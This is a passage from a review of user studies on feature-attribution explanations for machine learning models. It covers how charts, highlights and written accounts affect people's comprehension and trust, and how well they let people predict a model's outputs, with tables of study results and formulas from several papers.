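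Collaris and colleagues had expected experienced people to benefit more from the complex displays. They asked participants about their familiarity with charts, their enjoyment of demanding thinking and their knowledge of AI. Neither familiarity with charts nor knowledge of AI affected which display worked best. People who enjoyed demanding thinking did somewhat better on additivity with bar charts, but not with waterfall plots. In the combined data, people who knew more about AI found the displays more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. All three traits were self-reported, so a proper test of chart-reading skill might still reveal a difference.

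On this evidence, Collaris and colleagues advise against force plots and tentatively recommend bar charts. Their quiz tested whether people could read an explanation, and they assumed the explanation was accurate.

### When a clearer display lowers trust

A clear display can also reveal that a model is unfair. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed people seven scenarios in which a gradient-boosted model decided on loans using age, sex, education, occupation and working hours. In test data, the model granted loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

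The 438 participants in the main study each saw one of six displays. Four showed each feature's contribution: LIME's bar chart, SHAP's waterfall and force plots, and a table of coloured rows from a tool called ELI5. The other two were Ceteris-Paribus profiles, which are curves showing how the output would change if one feature changed, and Anchors, which gives an if-then rule that is enough to determine the prediction. The comprehension score counted correct answers about what the model decided, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards yes or no. Questionnaires measured perceived bias and trust. Higher numbers mean greater comprehension, perceived bias or trust.

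| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The force plot did better here than in the house-price quiz, perhaps because it showed five features instead of twelve. Comprehension was much higher for the four displays that state each feature's contribution than for the two that don't. The questions were about contributions, so this gap partly reflects how directly each display contained the answers. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that Ceteris-Paribus profiles were never meant to show feature importance.

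People with higher comprehension scores trusted the model less, although the correlation was modest (r = −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues' explanation is that people who understand a biased model notice the bias and therefore trust it less. A statistical analysis fits this explanation. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant link with trust.

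That analysis can't show what caused what, because participants answered all the questions in the same survey. Someone who distrusts a model for another reason may also call it unfair. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which they changed one thing at a time. The numbers below are differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
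|---|---|---|---|
| Add explicit values to the Ceteris-Paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Redesign the display to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Each result agrees with the account. The explicit values made the biased model easier to understand and led people to trust it less, while people trusted the fairer model more. The third experiment, the most worrying for anyone who relies on such displays, compared a simplified chart with one that showed extra curves when people moved the mouse over a feature. People who saw the busier version perceived less bias and trusted the model more, though the model was equally biased in both.

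If people lose trust only because they discover bias, displaying a fair model more clearly should leave trust unchanged or raise it. This would be the most informative test of the account, but it hasn't been done. If trust fell, something else about clear displays would be the cause, such as seeing a number next to the word "sex". This is possible, since some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory simply because age and sex were among its inputs. The experiment with the fairer model doesn't rule it out, because it varied the model's fairness and kept the style of display the same.

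Display design had a modest influence on trust compared with personal interest. Participants trusted the model much more when they expected it to grant them a loan or rightly refuse them one. The difference was 1.26 standard deviations, about five times the effect of adding explicit values, but it is a correlation, not an experimental result.

### Sentences instead of charts, simple scores instead of complex ones

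An attribution can be written in sentences instead of drawn as a chart. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats for QCancer, a statistical model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. The study also compared two ways of calculating the scores, SHAP and a simpler method called Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 sets one feature to the value of a healthy baseline patient, leaves the others unchanged and records how much the estimated risk changes.

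An Occlusion-1 score is easy to put into a sentence. For a fictitious 65-year-old with a predicted risk of 31.9%, the text version stated that difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.8%, age by 28.7%, indigestion by 22.1%, and so on. Each statement is easy to understand, but together they may confuse readers. The six scores shown for this patient add up to 108 percentage points, more than three times the predicted risk, because the risk factors reinforce each other and removing any one takes away much of the effect of the rest. SHAP avoids this double counting by averaging over many combinations of features, but this also makes its scores hard to put into words. For that reason, Rago and colleagues did not try a text version of SHAP.

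The study tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts, plus Occlusion-1 scores as either charts or text. Members of the public rated their own understanding, from 0 to 10, at 5.6 for SHAP charts, 5.5 for Occlusion-1 charts and 6.6 for Occlusion-1 text, so the simpler Occlusion-1 scores raised their ratings only when presented as text. Medical students gave ratings of 6.2, 6.8 and 6.7, so for them text had no advantage over a chart of the same scores. The public also trusted Occlusion-1 text more than SHAP charts, but the students trusted only the Occlusion-1 charts significantly more than SHAP charts.

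These ratings are weak evidence of actual understanding. Participants also had to pick the correct meaning of a feature's percentage from four descriptions. Only the medical students with Occlusion-1 scores did reliably better than guessing, and they were right only about 40% of the time. Neither group was significantly better at recognising the meaning of Occlusion-1 scores than of SHAP scores. Sentences therefore made members of the public feel they understood more, but there is no evidence that they did. The question may have been too hard to detect a difference, as Rago and colleagues note, but the options were short and plainly worded.

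### Phrases and written accounts for language models

The displays so far explained small models with short inputs. A prompt for a large language model may run to hundreds of words, and a heatmap that colours each one separately is slow to compute and tiring to read. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users group words and then gives each group a single score. If a user groups "not bad" in the earlier example, the phrase gets +0.30, which is the model's actual output, and readers don't have to interpret a faint negative tint on "bad".

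To compute the scores, CafGa removes random sets of groups from the prompt and queries the model ten times for each altered version. It then measures the share of responses that contain a chosen answer, such as "no", and estimates Shapley values from these shares with a weighted regression.

Boyle and colleagues give an example with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt described a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare and a customer who loves steak but won't eat raw meat, and the model rightly advised against a visit. With one score per sentence, two sentences stood out, but it was unclear which facts in them had mattered. When the user scored phrases such as "signature and only dish" separately, the decisive facts turned out to have contributed strongly.

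Users who choose their own groups could keep regrouping until the result looks reasonable, whether or not it is correct. As a safeguard, CafGa removes the highest-scoring groups first and plots how quickly the model's answer changes, then repeats the test by adding them back. In the restaurant example, the resulting accuracy score rose from 0.77 to 0.96 with the finer groups. Boyle and colleagues admit that the check is partly circular, because the attribution scores also come from removing words.

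In the user study, ten people made explanations with the tool. Four machine learning experts then compared ten of these with explanations from two automatic methods, and preferred the human-made one 64% of the time. The study shows that the tool is usable, but nobody had to predict the model's behaviour or find a fault in it, so the experts' preference may only mean that sensible phrases look better than odd ones. The four novices among the makers struggled with the tool, rating its ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, against 5.0 for the six with machine learning experience.

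*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a tool that adds a written explanation to the heatmap. The tool explains OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Its heatmap is a grid that shows how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the answer. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL, receives an image of the grid and a list of the highest scores, and writes a few paragraphs about them. Other pages of the tool describe OLMo 2's internal workings in a similar way.

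Eighteen computer science students tried ELIA and answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices got 95% right and the most experienced users 100%, which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that the tool reduced the barriers for beginners. But they report no results for people who saw the heatmap without the text, so the questions may have been easy. With only 18 people and scores this close to the maximum, the study was also unlikely to detect a difference between novices and experts. Even with its written explanation, the heatmap had the lowest median rating for ease of use in the study, 3 out of 5.

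A written account can also introduce errors. ELIA splits its text into separate claims and checks them against the data, and about 90% of the claims on the heatmap page passed. That figure overstates the text's accuracy, because some checks cover only part of a claim. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the text credited the word "of" with "ensuring the model correctly identified the context" and answered "Paris". ELIA marked the claim as verified because the average score for "of" was above a threshold, but the heatmap doesn't show that the word had that effect.

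## How people reason from attributions to a guess about the model

Someone who reads every bar or colour correctly still has to turn the scores into a guess about the model's output. To see how people do this, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates in *CoAX* to think aloud while guessing how a model would label cases, each described by five pieces of data. For example, one model sorted wines into two types using their alcohol content, pH and three other measurements. For each case, the students guessed without an explanation, usually guessed again with one, and then saw the model's answer.

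Each explanation was either an attribution display or an importance display. The attribution display used signed bars to show how far each feature pushed the prediction towards Type 1 or Type 2. The importance display showed only the scores that supported the model's prediction, without showing which type the model had predicted.

### What people do with the scores

With signed bars, all the students added up the bars on each side and chose the type with the larger total. They often looked only at the longest bars unless the totals were close.

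Importance bars led to more varied reasoning. Some students still tried to add the scores, but had to work out from earlier cases which type each score supported. One concluded that low sulphates meant Type 1 and high sulphates meant Type 2. Others picked out the current wine's most important features and tried to recall wines with similar values for them. A few looked for patterns in the importance scores alone. One decided that a wine was Type 1 whenever "Vinegar Taint" was more important than alcohol, regardless of the amount of either. This rule ignores useful information, because a feature's importance depends on its value.

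Some students stopped using the explanation and, like people without one, relied only on a few features that seemed to matter in general. One did this after several guesses based on the importance scores turned out wrong.

### Simulating the strategies

Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into a computer simulation, also called CoAX. It builds on instance-based learning, a psychological theory in which people make decisions by recalling similar cases. When a simulated person sees a new case $x$, each remembered case $x'$ gets a weight

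$$S(x,x') = e^{-\alpha\, d(x,x') + A}, \qquad A = -\lambda \ln \Delta t.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two cases, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. $\Delta t$ is the time since the person saw the old case, and $\lambda$ is the rate of forgetting, which the researchers fixed at 0.5. A case seen four times as long ago therefore counts half as much. If $A$ falls below a threshold $\rho$, the person can't recall the case at all. The probability of guessing label $y$ is that label's share of the total weight:

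$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{x':\,y'=y} S(x,x')}{\sum_{x'} S(x,x')}.$$

Suppose someone remembers a Type 1 wine from four minutes ago, at a distance of 0.02 from the new wine, and a Type 2 wine from one minute ago, at a distance of 0.05. With $\alpha = 25$, the weights are 0.30 and 0.29. The first wine is more similar, but the second is more recent, so the person is about equally likely to guess either type.

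The recall strategies differ in how they measure the distance between a new case and remembered ones. People who recall cases by their most important features compare only those features. People who rely on importance patterns compare the importance scores, not the feature values. People who ignore the explanation compare the few features that best separated the two types in the cases they remember.

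Adding up scores needs a different formula:

$$P(\text{Type 1}) = \sigma\Bigl(\zeta \sum_r a_r\, y_r\Bigr).$$

Here, $a_r$ is the size of feature $r$'s score, and $y_r$ is $+1$ if the feature points to Type 1 and $-1$ if it points to Type 2. The function $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability, and $\zeta$ sets how strongly the person responds to that total. Signed bars show each $y_r$ directly. With importance bars, people have to infer the direction from memory, and getting it wrong for one large score can reverse their answer.

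### Accuracy with the bars visible and hidden

The main study had 335 online participants, each assigned to one display and one dataset. The models were a small neural network for the wine data and gradient-boosted decision trees for the income and forest-type data. In each of two sessions, participants practised on 10 cases with feedback. They then guessed the model's output 18 times with the explanation on screen and 18 times without it. The researchers excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension test, so the results come from people who could read the displays.

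| Correct guesses of the model's output | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw an explanation | 68% | 58% | 61% |
| Importance bars, visible | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Importance bars, hidden after practice | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| Signed bars, visible | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Signed bars, hidden after practice | 80% | 57% | 67% |

People were highly accurate when they could see the signed bars, partly because they could get the answer by adding up the bars. When the bars disappeared in the forest task, accuracy fell from 95% to 57%, about the same as for people who had never seen an explanation.

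Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that practice with either display had a lasting benefit. Their pairwise tests support this in only one of six comparisons, for people who had practised on wines with importance bars. But the groups without explanations were small, with roughly 16 people per dataset if assignment followed the planned proportions, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

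To estimate which strategy each person used, the researchers fitted the simulated strategies to the 18 answers from each test and kept the best fit. When importance bars were visible, adding up scores, the most accurate strategy, was the best fit for 37–39% of sessions. Recall by the most important features was the best fit for 18–37%, and importance patterns for 3–7%. The remaining 22–35% best fitted a strategy that ignored the explanation. Overall, random guessing best described about 14% of participants.

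The simulation closely reproduced the groups' average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.988, but the simulated people had settings fitted to the real participants' answers, which made a close match easier to achieve. Predicting individual answers is harder. With signed bars, CoAX assigned an average probability of about 73% to the answers people chose, compared with 65% for the best of three general-purpose machine learning models. With importance bars, the figures were 68% and 55%.

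However, CoAX has more adjustable settings than the other models, which makes a close fit easier. CoAX scores slightly better than the others on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra settings, for importance bars and for no explanation. For signed bars, two of the general-purpose models score better than CoAX, although the paper marks CoAX as the best. The students' own descriptions are therefore better evidence for the strategies than the statistical fit.

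### Conclusions the scores don't support

People who can add up the bars may still draw conclusions that the bars don't support. In the house-price quiz, for example, nearly everyone thought a SHAP score showed what would happen if a feature increased. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about such mistakes, using SHAP bars and two other explanations of a neural network that scored requests for a higher credit limit. The interviewees generally understood what each display showed, but when they needed information it did not contain, they often made up assumptions about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from them.

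Giving people more information, through a dashboard or a chatbot that supplied further explanations on request, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that explains why the current display can't answer the question and then provides a display that can. In a study with 316 people, this chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

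### Belief bias can change which method looks best

People often fill gaps in an explanation with what they already believe. Psychologists first studied belief bias in logic puzzles. For example, "All birds are animals and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is a valid argument, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats because they know that birds fly.

In forward simulation, belief bias leads people to give the answer they think is right instead of the one they expect from the model. If the model is usually right, they score well without learning anything about it. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) therefore tested explanations of two versions of BERT that answered questions by selecting words from a passage. One was a good model, and they trained the other to behave strangely by selecting the first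 place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared.

The 123 participants guessed which words the model would select and then saw its answer. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights on the ten highest-scoring words, with scores computed either by integrated gradients or by plain gradients, which use only the gradient at the input. The results leave out each person's first 15 questions, which served as training.

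| Participants' answers | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model: matched the model | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Strange model: matched the model | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Strange model: matched the true answer | 48% | 22% | 6% |

Without highlights, people kept predicting that the strange model would give the correct answer, even though they saw its actual answer after every question. Both kinds of highlights helped. Integrated gradients worked better for the good model, but plain gradients worked better for the strange one, where people could not rely on their own knowledge.

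The reversal also depends on leaving out the training questions. With all questions included, plain gradients were ahead for the good model too, by 82% to 71%, apparently because people took longer to learn from integrated gradients. The highlights could contain the model's answer, so some participants may have picked out that answer without discovering the rule.

In a second experiment, 48 people compared highlights from two models and chose the one they thought would perform better. When one model was good and the other strange, they chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, which was not a significant difference. González and colleagues then replaced the strange model with a smaller BERT that made more mistakes but behaved sensibly. Accuracy with integrated gradients dropped to 52%, no better than guessing, while accuracy with plain gradients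 was 85%. In half of the comments about integrated gradients in this comparison, participants complained that irrelevant words were highlighted. Those words may still have influenced the model, so the less plausible highlights could have been more correct.

### Comparing the map with one's own

A reader who finds a highlighted word irrelevant is comparing the display with an idea of what it should look like. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, made this comparison the basis of a mathematical theory. They propose that people first expect an AI to classify an image as they would. When they see its saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn for each possible label, and shift towards the label with the closer match. For an image $x$, a map $e$ and a label $c$, Bayes' rule gives

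$$P(c \mid e,x) = \frac{p(e \mid c,x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c',x)\,P(c' \mid x)}, \qquad p(e \mid c,x) = \lambda\, e^{-\lambda\,(1-\text{sim}_c)}.$$

$P(c \mid x)$ is the person's belief before seeing the map. The similarity $\text{sim}_c$ between the AI's map and the person's own map for label $c$ runs from 0, when the maps share no highlighted pixels, to 1, when their patterns are the same. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly people respond to a mismatch, and is unrelated to the forgetting rate in CoAX.

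In one trial, the labels were "toaster" and "quill". Suppose a person is 80% sure that the AI chose "toaster", but the map has a similarity of 0.3 to the area they would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to the area they would mark for a quill. With $\lambda = 5$, the map is about 12 times as likely if the AI chose "quill" than if it chose "toaster", so the person's belief in "quill" rises from 20% to 75%.

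Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs that ResNet-50, an image classifier, had labelled. For each one, 41 people without a map and 46 people with one guessed which of two labels the classifier had chosen. Another 137 people marked the areas they considered important for one of the labels. People without maps guessed the photograph's correct label 73% of the time, as if they expected the classifier to be right. The maps made guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the classifier was wrong, and about 3 points less accurate when it was right.

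Across the images, the theory's predictions of people's accuracy correlated at 0.86 with their actual accuracy. Part of this correlation must come from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took directly from the group without maps. But the full theory predicted answers better than the starting beliefs alone, so the comparison with people's own drawings also contributed.

The maps raised people's accuracy at predicting the model by eight points on average, but lowered it for 33 of the 89 images. The average depends heavily on the choice of images, because ResNet-50 had misclassified 59 of them. If the same effects held for a model that was right more than about 82% of the time, the maps would make people slightly worse at predicting it overall.

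*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) suggests that people make a similar comparison with text. In the study, 136 people used an AI that answered questions about a passage and was right half the time. Participants found highlights drawn by people more helpful than highlights computed from the model. Integrated gradients got the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust. The people who saw them performed best, but performance did not differ significantly between displays. Pafla and colleagues suspect that participants judged highlights by how well they matched the words participants would have marked themselves. Judging this way would make a wrong answer more convincing when its highlights look sensible. In general, participants who trusted the AI more performed worse. This may not hold for a more accurate AI, because distrust is a good policy when half the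 answers are wrong.

### What people can learn without knowing the task

Prior beliefs can mislead people, but without them an explanation is much less useful. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an alien who knows no human language and watches an AI sort articles by topic. If the AI highlights "basketball" whenever it chooses "sports", the alien can learn the association and better predict the AI's choices. But the alien doesn't know whether articles about basketball belong under sports, so it can't use the highlights to tell when the AI is wrong.

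The formal argument starts from how an explanation $E$ is made. Software computes it from the model $g$ and the input $X$, without access to the true answer $Y$. Once the model and the input are given, the explanation therefore adds nothing about the truth:

$$P(Y \mid X, g, E) = P(Y \mid X, g).$$

Chen and colleagues also assume that the model's output is the best prediction anyone could get from the model, so a person with no knowledge of the task can do no better than accept it, with or without an explanation. The explanation can still help that person predict the model's output when it is hidden. People need knowledge of the task to judge the truth or catch the model's errors, but not to learn what the model does.

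A signed bar chart may be an exception, because it shows that a decision was close when the scores for and against it nearly cancel out. Even the alien could use this as a warning, provided that close decisions are wrong more often. The argument therefore applies best to explanations that show nothing about the model's confidence.

According to Chen and colleagues, people can spot errors by using what they know about which information should matter or how it should affect the answer. For example, someone who thinks race is irrelevant to whether a defendant will reoffend may doubt a prediction based on race. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a similar point about checking an AI's advice. To verify a route through a maze, a person must know what counts as a valid path.

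In an experiment, 242 people agreed with an AI less often when they knew what the features were. They used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. They also saw an invented AI prediction and a label showing which feature was more important. They agreed with the AI 71% of the time when the researchers hid the features' names and called them A and B, and 54% of the time when they saw the names.

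Of those who saw the names, 70 believed that education mattered more than age and that both raised income. They agreed with expected predictions 91% of the time when the explanation showed education as the main reason, and 84% when it showed age. They agreed with unexpected predictions at most 25% of the time, so the prediction affected agreement far more than the explanation did. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, and Chen and colleagues note that it does not directly test their theorems.

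### Explaining a puzzling word

Knowledge of the task can also lead people to reject a correct explanation. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review. An explanation that highlights this word can seem absurd to someone who doesn't know that the fake reviews were about Chicago hotels and that people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the neighbourhood.

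Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied words that predict an unexpected sentiment in Amazon reviews. They trained a logistic regression for each of five product categories, using 200,000 reviews per category. "Problems" counted towards a positive review because customers write phrases such as "no more problems". "Fit" counted towards a negative review of car products because customers expect products to fit and mention fit mainly when they don't.

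The researchers gave 300 people four puzzling words each. They asked them to judge whether each word pointed to a positive or negative review, list situations in which it would, and decide whether an AI should treat it as strong evidence. People without help got the direction right 50% of the time. Only 25% of their answers were right about both the direction and the strength of the evidence, the rate expected from guessing.

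The other participants had one or two of these aids: a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, a sample of those reviews, and common phrases containing the word. The table shows where each aid did significantly better than no help.

| Aid | Right direction | Right direction and value as evidence | Valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Reviews | no | yes | yes |
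| Phrases | yes | no | yes |
| Pie chart and reviews | yes | yes | no |
| Pie chart and phrases | yes | yes | yes |

People who saw the pie chart got the direction right, unsurprisingly, since the chart makes it almost obvious. But they did not get better at explaining why the word pointed that way, or find the AI more understandable or trustworthy. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept an association without understanding it. Only the pie chart with phrases improved all three results. Both combinations also made people feel they understood the AI better, but no aid made them more confident in their individual judgments.

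Participants judged single words and never whole reviews, so the study does not show that understanding a puzzling word helps people predict the model's output. The models were also unusually simple. If a logistic regression counts "problems" towards a positive review, it does so even in "nothing but problems". A language model can treat the same word differently in different phrases, so an explanation would have to fit the particular sentence.

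## Whether attributions help people predict the model's output

Someone who has learned that the model counts the word "problems" towards a positive review may still be unable to predict its output for the next review. In four forward simulation experiments that gave no explanations for the test inputs, attributions helped people only a little. Researchers disagree about whether this is due to a weakness in the attributions or in the experiments.

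### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to separate the effect of explanations from everything else that might help people. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two small neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 81% accuracy. The other judged from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000, with 83% accuracy. The forward test had four phases:

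1. Study 16 examples with the true label and the network's output.
2. Predict the output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the output for the cases from phase 2 again, without explanations.

In a second, counterfactual test, students saw a case with the network's output and predicted the output for an edited version of the case. They did this first without an explanation of the original and then with one. The network classified half of the test cases correctly, so a student who always gave the true label in the forward test would score 50%.

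Hase and Bansal tried five kinds of explanation. The table gives the results for LIME, the only ordinary feature attribution method among them. Each row combines results from either the two tests or the two datasets, and the starting accuracy is an average over all students.

| Results for | Accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, both tests | 62.7% | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 |
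| Incomes, both tests | 70.7% | +11.3 | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Forward test, both datasets | 69.7% | +5.7 | −3.4 to +14.8 |
| Counterfactual test, both datasets | 63.1% | +5.3 | −5.3 to +15.8 |

The income result is the only clear success for LIME, but it is less certain than its p-value of 0.014 suggests. It is one of ten comparisons across methods and datasets, and it would not be significant after a strict correction for that number. Practice could also have contributed to the gain, because the students had studied the examples twice by phase 4 and no group did so without explanations. Practice alone probably doesn't explain it, though, since the other four methods raised accuracy on incomes by only zero to five points.

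One film review illustrates how LIME can fail. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" became "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME had given every word it listed a weight below 0.04, so the explanation gave no reason to expect these changes to matter. Students nevertheless gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods for film reviews. Across all methods, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people made better predictions from explanations they rated more highly.

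In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) gave people more examples to learn from. Thirty crowdworkers each read 60 film reviews that BERT had classified. They saw highlights on 40 of the reviews and had to guess BERT's output for the other 20. Each group's highlights came from LIME, from BERT's attention weights (internal numbers that set how much the model draws on each word) or from randomly chosen words. BERT was 93.5% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it had misclassified half of them.

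Workers who had studied random highlights guessed 75% of the outputs correctly, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. None of these differences was statistically significant. The p-value for random highlights against LIME was 0.35, which implies that the gap would have had to be roughly 15 points to be significant. No group studied the reviews without highlights, so the experiment doesn't test whether highlights help more than plain examples.

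### Saliency maps for photographs

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps helped people predict a classifier's output, but only slightly. In their study, 64 people with a technical background predicted whether VGG16, an image classifier adapted to recognise 20 kinds of object, would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. With each photograph they saw 12 similar ones and the classifier's results for them, which were six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms.

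Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the 12 examples. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces the output score back through the network to the pixels. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were asked about, so the maps could not reveal the answer. The examples stayed on screen, so nobody had to remember them.

People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without maps 55.1% (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer per 14 photographs. The classifier detected the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so both groups would have done better by always predicting that it would, but nobody had told them how often it did.

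Participants mostly expected the classifier to be right. Across both groups, they correctly predicted 79% of its correct detections but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. Maps are least useful for misses because they highlight the evidence the classifier found, and it finds hardly any when it misses an animal.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the classifier responded to. Among people who saw maps, 84% of the features listed were ones a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% among people who didn't. Properties of the whole picture, such as contrast or lighting, may also affect the classifier, but a map can't highlight them because they have no specific location. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may lead people to neglect these properties.

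### Editing reviews to lower the model's confidence

Arora and colleagues thought that people might learn more by experimenting with a model than by watching it. They divided 173 participants into seven groups of about 25. Each participant spent about 90 minutes on 20 training and 10 test hotel reviews. For each review, participants guessed whether the model had classified it as genuine or fake, then had three minutes to edit it to make the model less confident in its answer. After each change, they could see the model's new output and confidence, and during training the highlights changed too.

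The edits had to preserve the guest's experience. People could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they could not add that the staff were unfriendly. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so they saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

Two of the seven groups worked with the logistic regression, either without explanations or with highlights based on its weights. The other five worked with BERT. One of these had no explanations, one saw LIME highlights and one saw integrated gradients highlights. For the last two groups, the researchers had BERT classify 13,700 more hotel reviews and trained a linear model to copy its answers. The linear model matched 88% of them. One group saw highlights based on the linear model's weights, and the other saw these highlights and a global list of the 20 most influential words for each class. Participants saw the highlights and the list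 only during their own training.

| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Confidence reduction in training (points) | Confidence reduction in test (points) | Outputs flipped in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression, its own weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
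| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT, linear model's weights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, linear model's weights and word list | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, even for the logistic regression, which researchers often consider easy to interpret. Results varied much more when people edited the text to lower the model's confidence. During training, every kind of highlight except LIME helped them do this, which is unsurprising because the highlights marked the words to change. In the test, only the group that had studied the word list clearly outperformed the group without explanations, lowering BERT's confidence by 14 points more (confidence interval 9 to 20).

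Two smaller benefits are uncertain because their intervals include zero. Highlights from the linear model, without the list, gave a benefit of 5 points in the test, and the logistic regression's own weights gave 3. For the weights, the paper's text reports significance at the 0.05 level, but its table indicates only the 0.1 level.

The list may have worked better because it gave people words to add, while highlights can only mark words already in the review. In the test, 18% of insertions contained a word from the list, although people could no longer see it. The list was also the same for all 20 training reviews, so it was probably easier to remember than highlights that changed every time. But the list group also saw highlights, so this is not a pure comparison of global and local explanations.

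People in the LIME group used its highlights. They made 57% of their first deletions and 67% of their first substitutions in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. LIME failed because changing these words lowered BERT's confidence less than changing the words that the other methods highlighted.

The best editors were no better than others at guessing the output. The logistic regression shows how this can happen. It computes a total

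$$s = b + \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ measures how prominent word $i$ is in the review, $w_i$ is the word's weight and $b$ is a constant. The sign of $s$ decides between "genuine" and "fake". Deleting word $j$ changes the total by about $-w_j x_j$, so an editor needs to know only one weight. To guess the output, a person has to estimate the sum over all the words. The guessing score was also a blunt measure, because it combined training and test reviews and even included the first guess, which people made before they had seen any explanation.

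### Why the results differ

People predict a model's output for an input much better when they can see an explanation of that input. The table compares the experiments above with two from the previous section.

| Experiment | Explanation of the test input | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal, two networks, LIME, forward test | hidden | 70% | 75% |
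| Alqaraawi and colleagues, VGG16, saliency maps | hidden | 55% | 61% |
| Arora and colleagues, BERT, LIME | hidden | 57% | 56% |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues, forest types, signed bars | hidden | 58% | 57% |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues, forest types, signed bars | visible | 58% | 95% |
| González and colleagues, strange BERT, integrated gradients | visible | 16% | 58% |

As with the "not bad" chart, a visible explanation can reveal the model's output. Pruthi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which software highlights the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one, so anyone who notices the pattern can predict every output.

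González and colleagues object to hiding the explanations during the test, arguing that people then have to learn the model's behaviour from far too few examples and will fall back on their own beliefs. In their experiment, accuracy with highlights rose after about 15 questions. Hase and Bansal's students had only 16 examples, could not look back at them during the test, and complained that they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Memory problems can't fully explain the weak results, though. Alqaraawi and colleagues kept the examples on screen, and Arora and colleagues tested people after every second training review, but both found at most a small improvement in prediction.

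The mix of cases matters too, because people can often predict a good model by solving the task themselves. If a model with two possible outputs has accuracy $a$, a person has accuracy $h$ and the two make mistakes independently, the person's own answers will match the model's with probability

$$A = ah + (1-a)(1-h).$$

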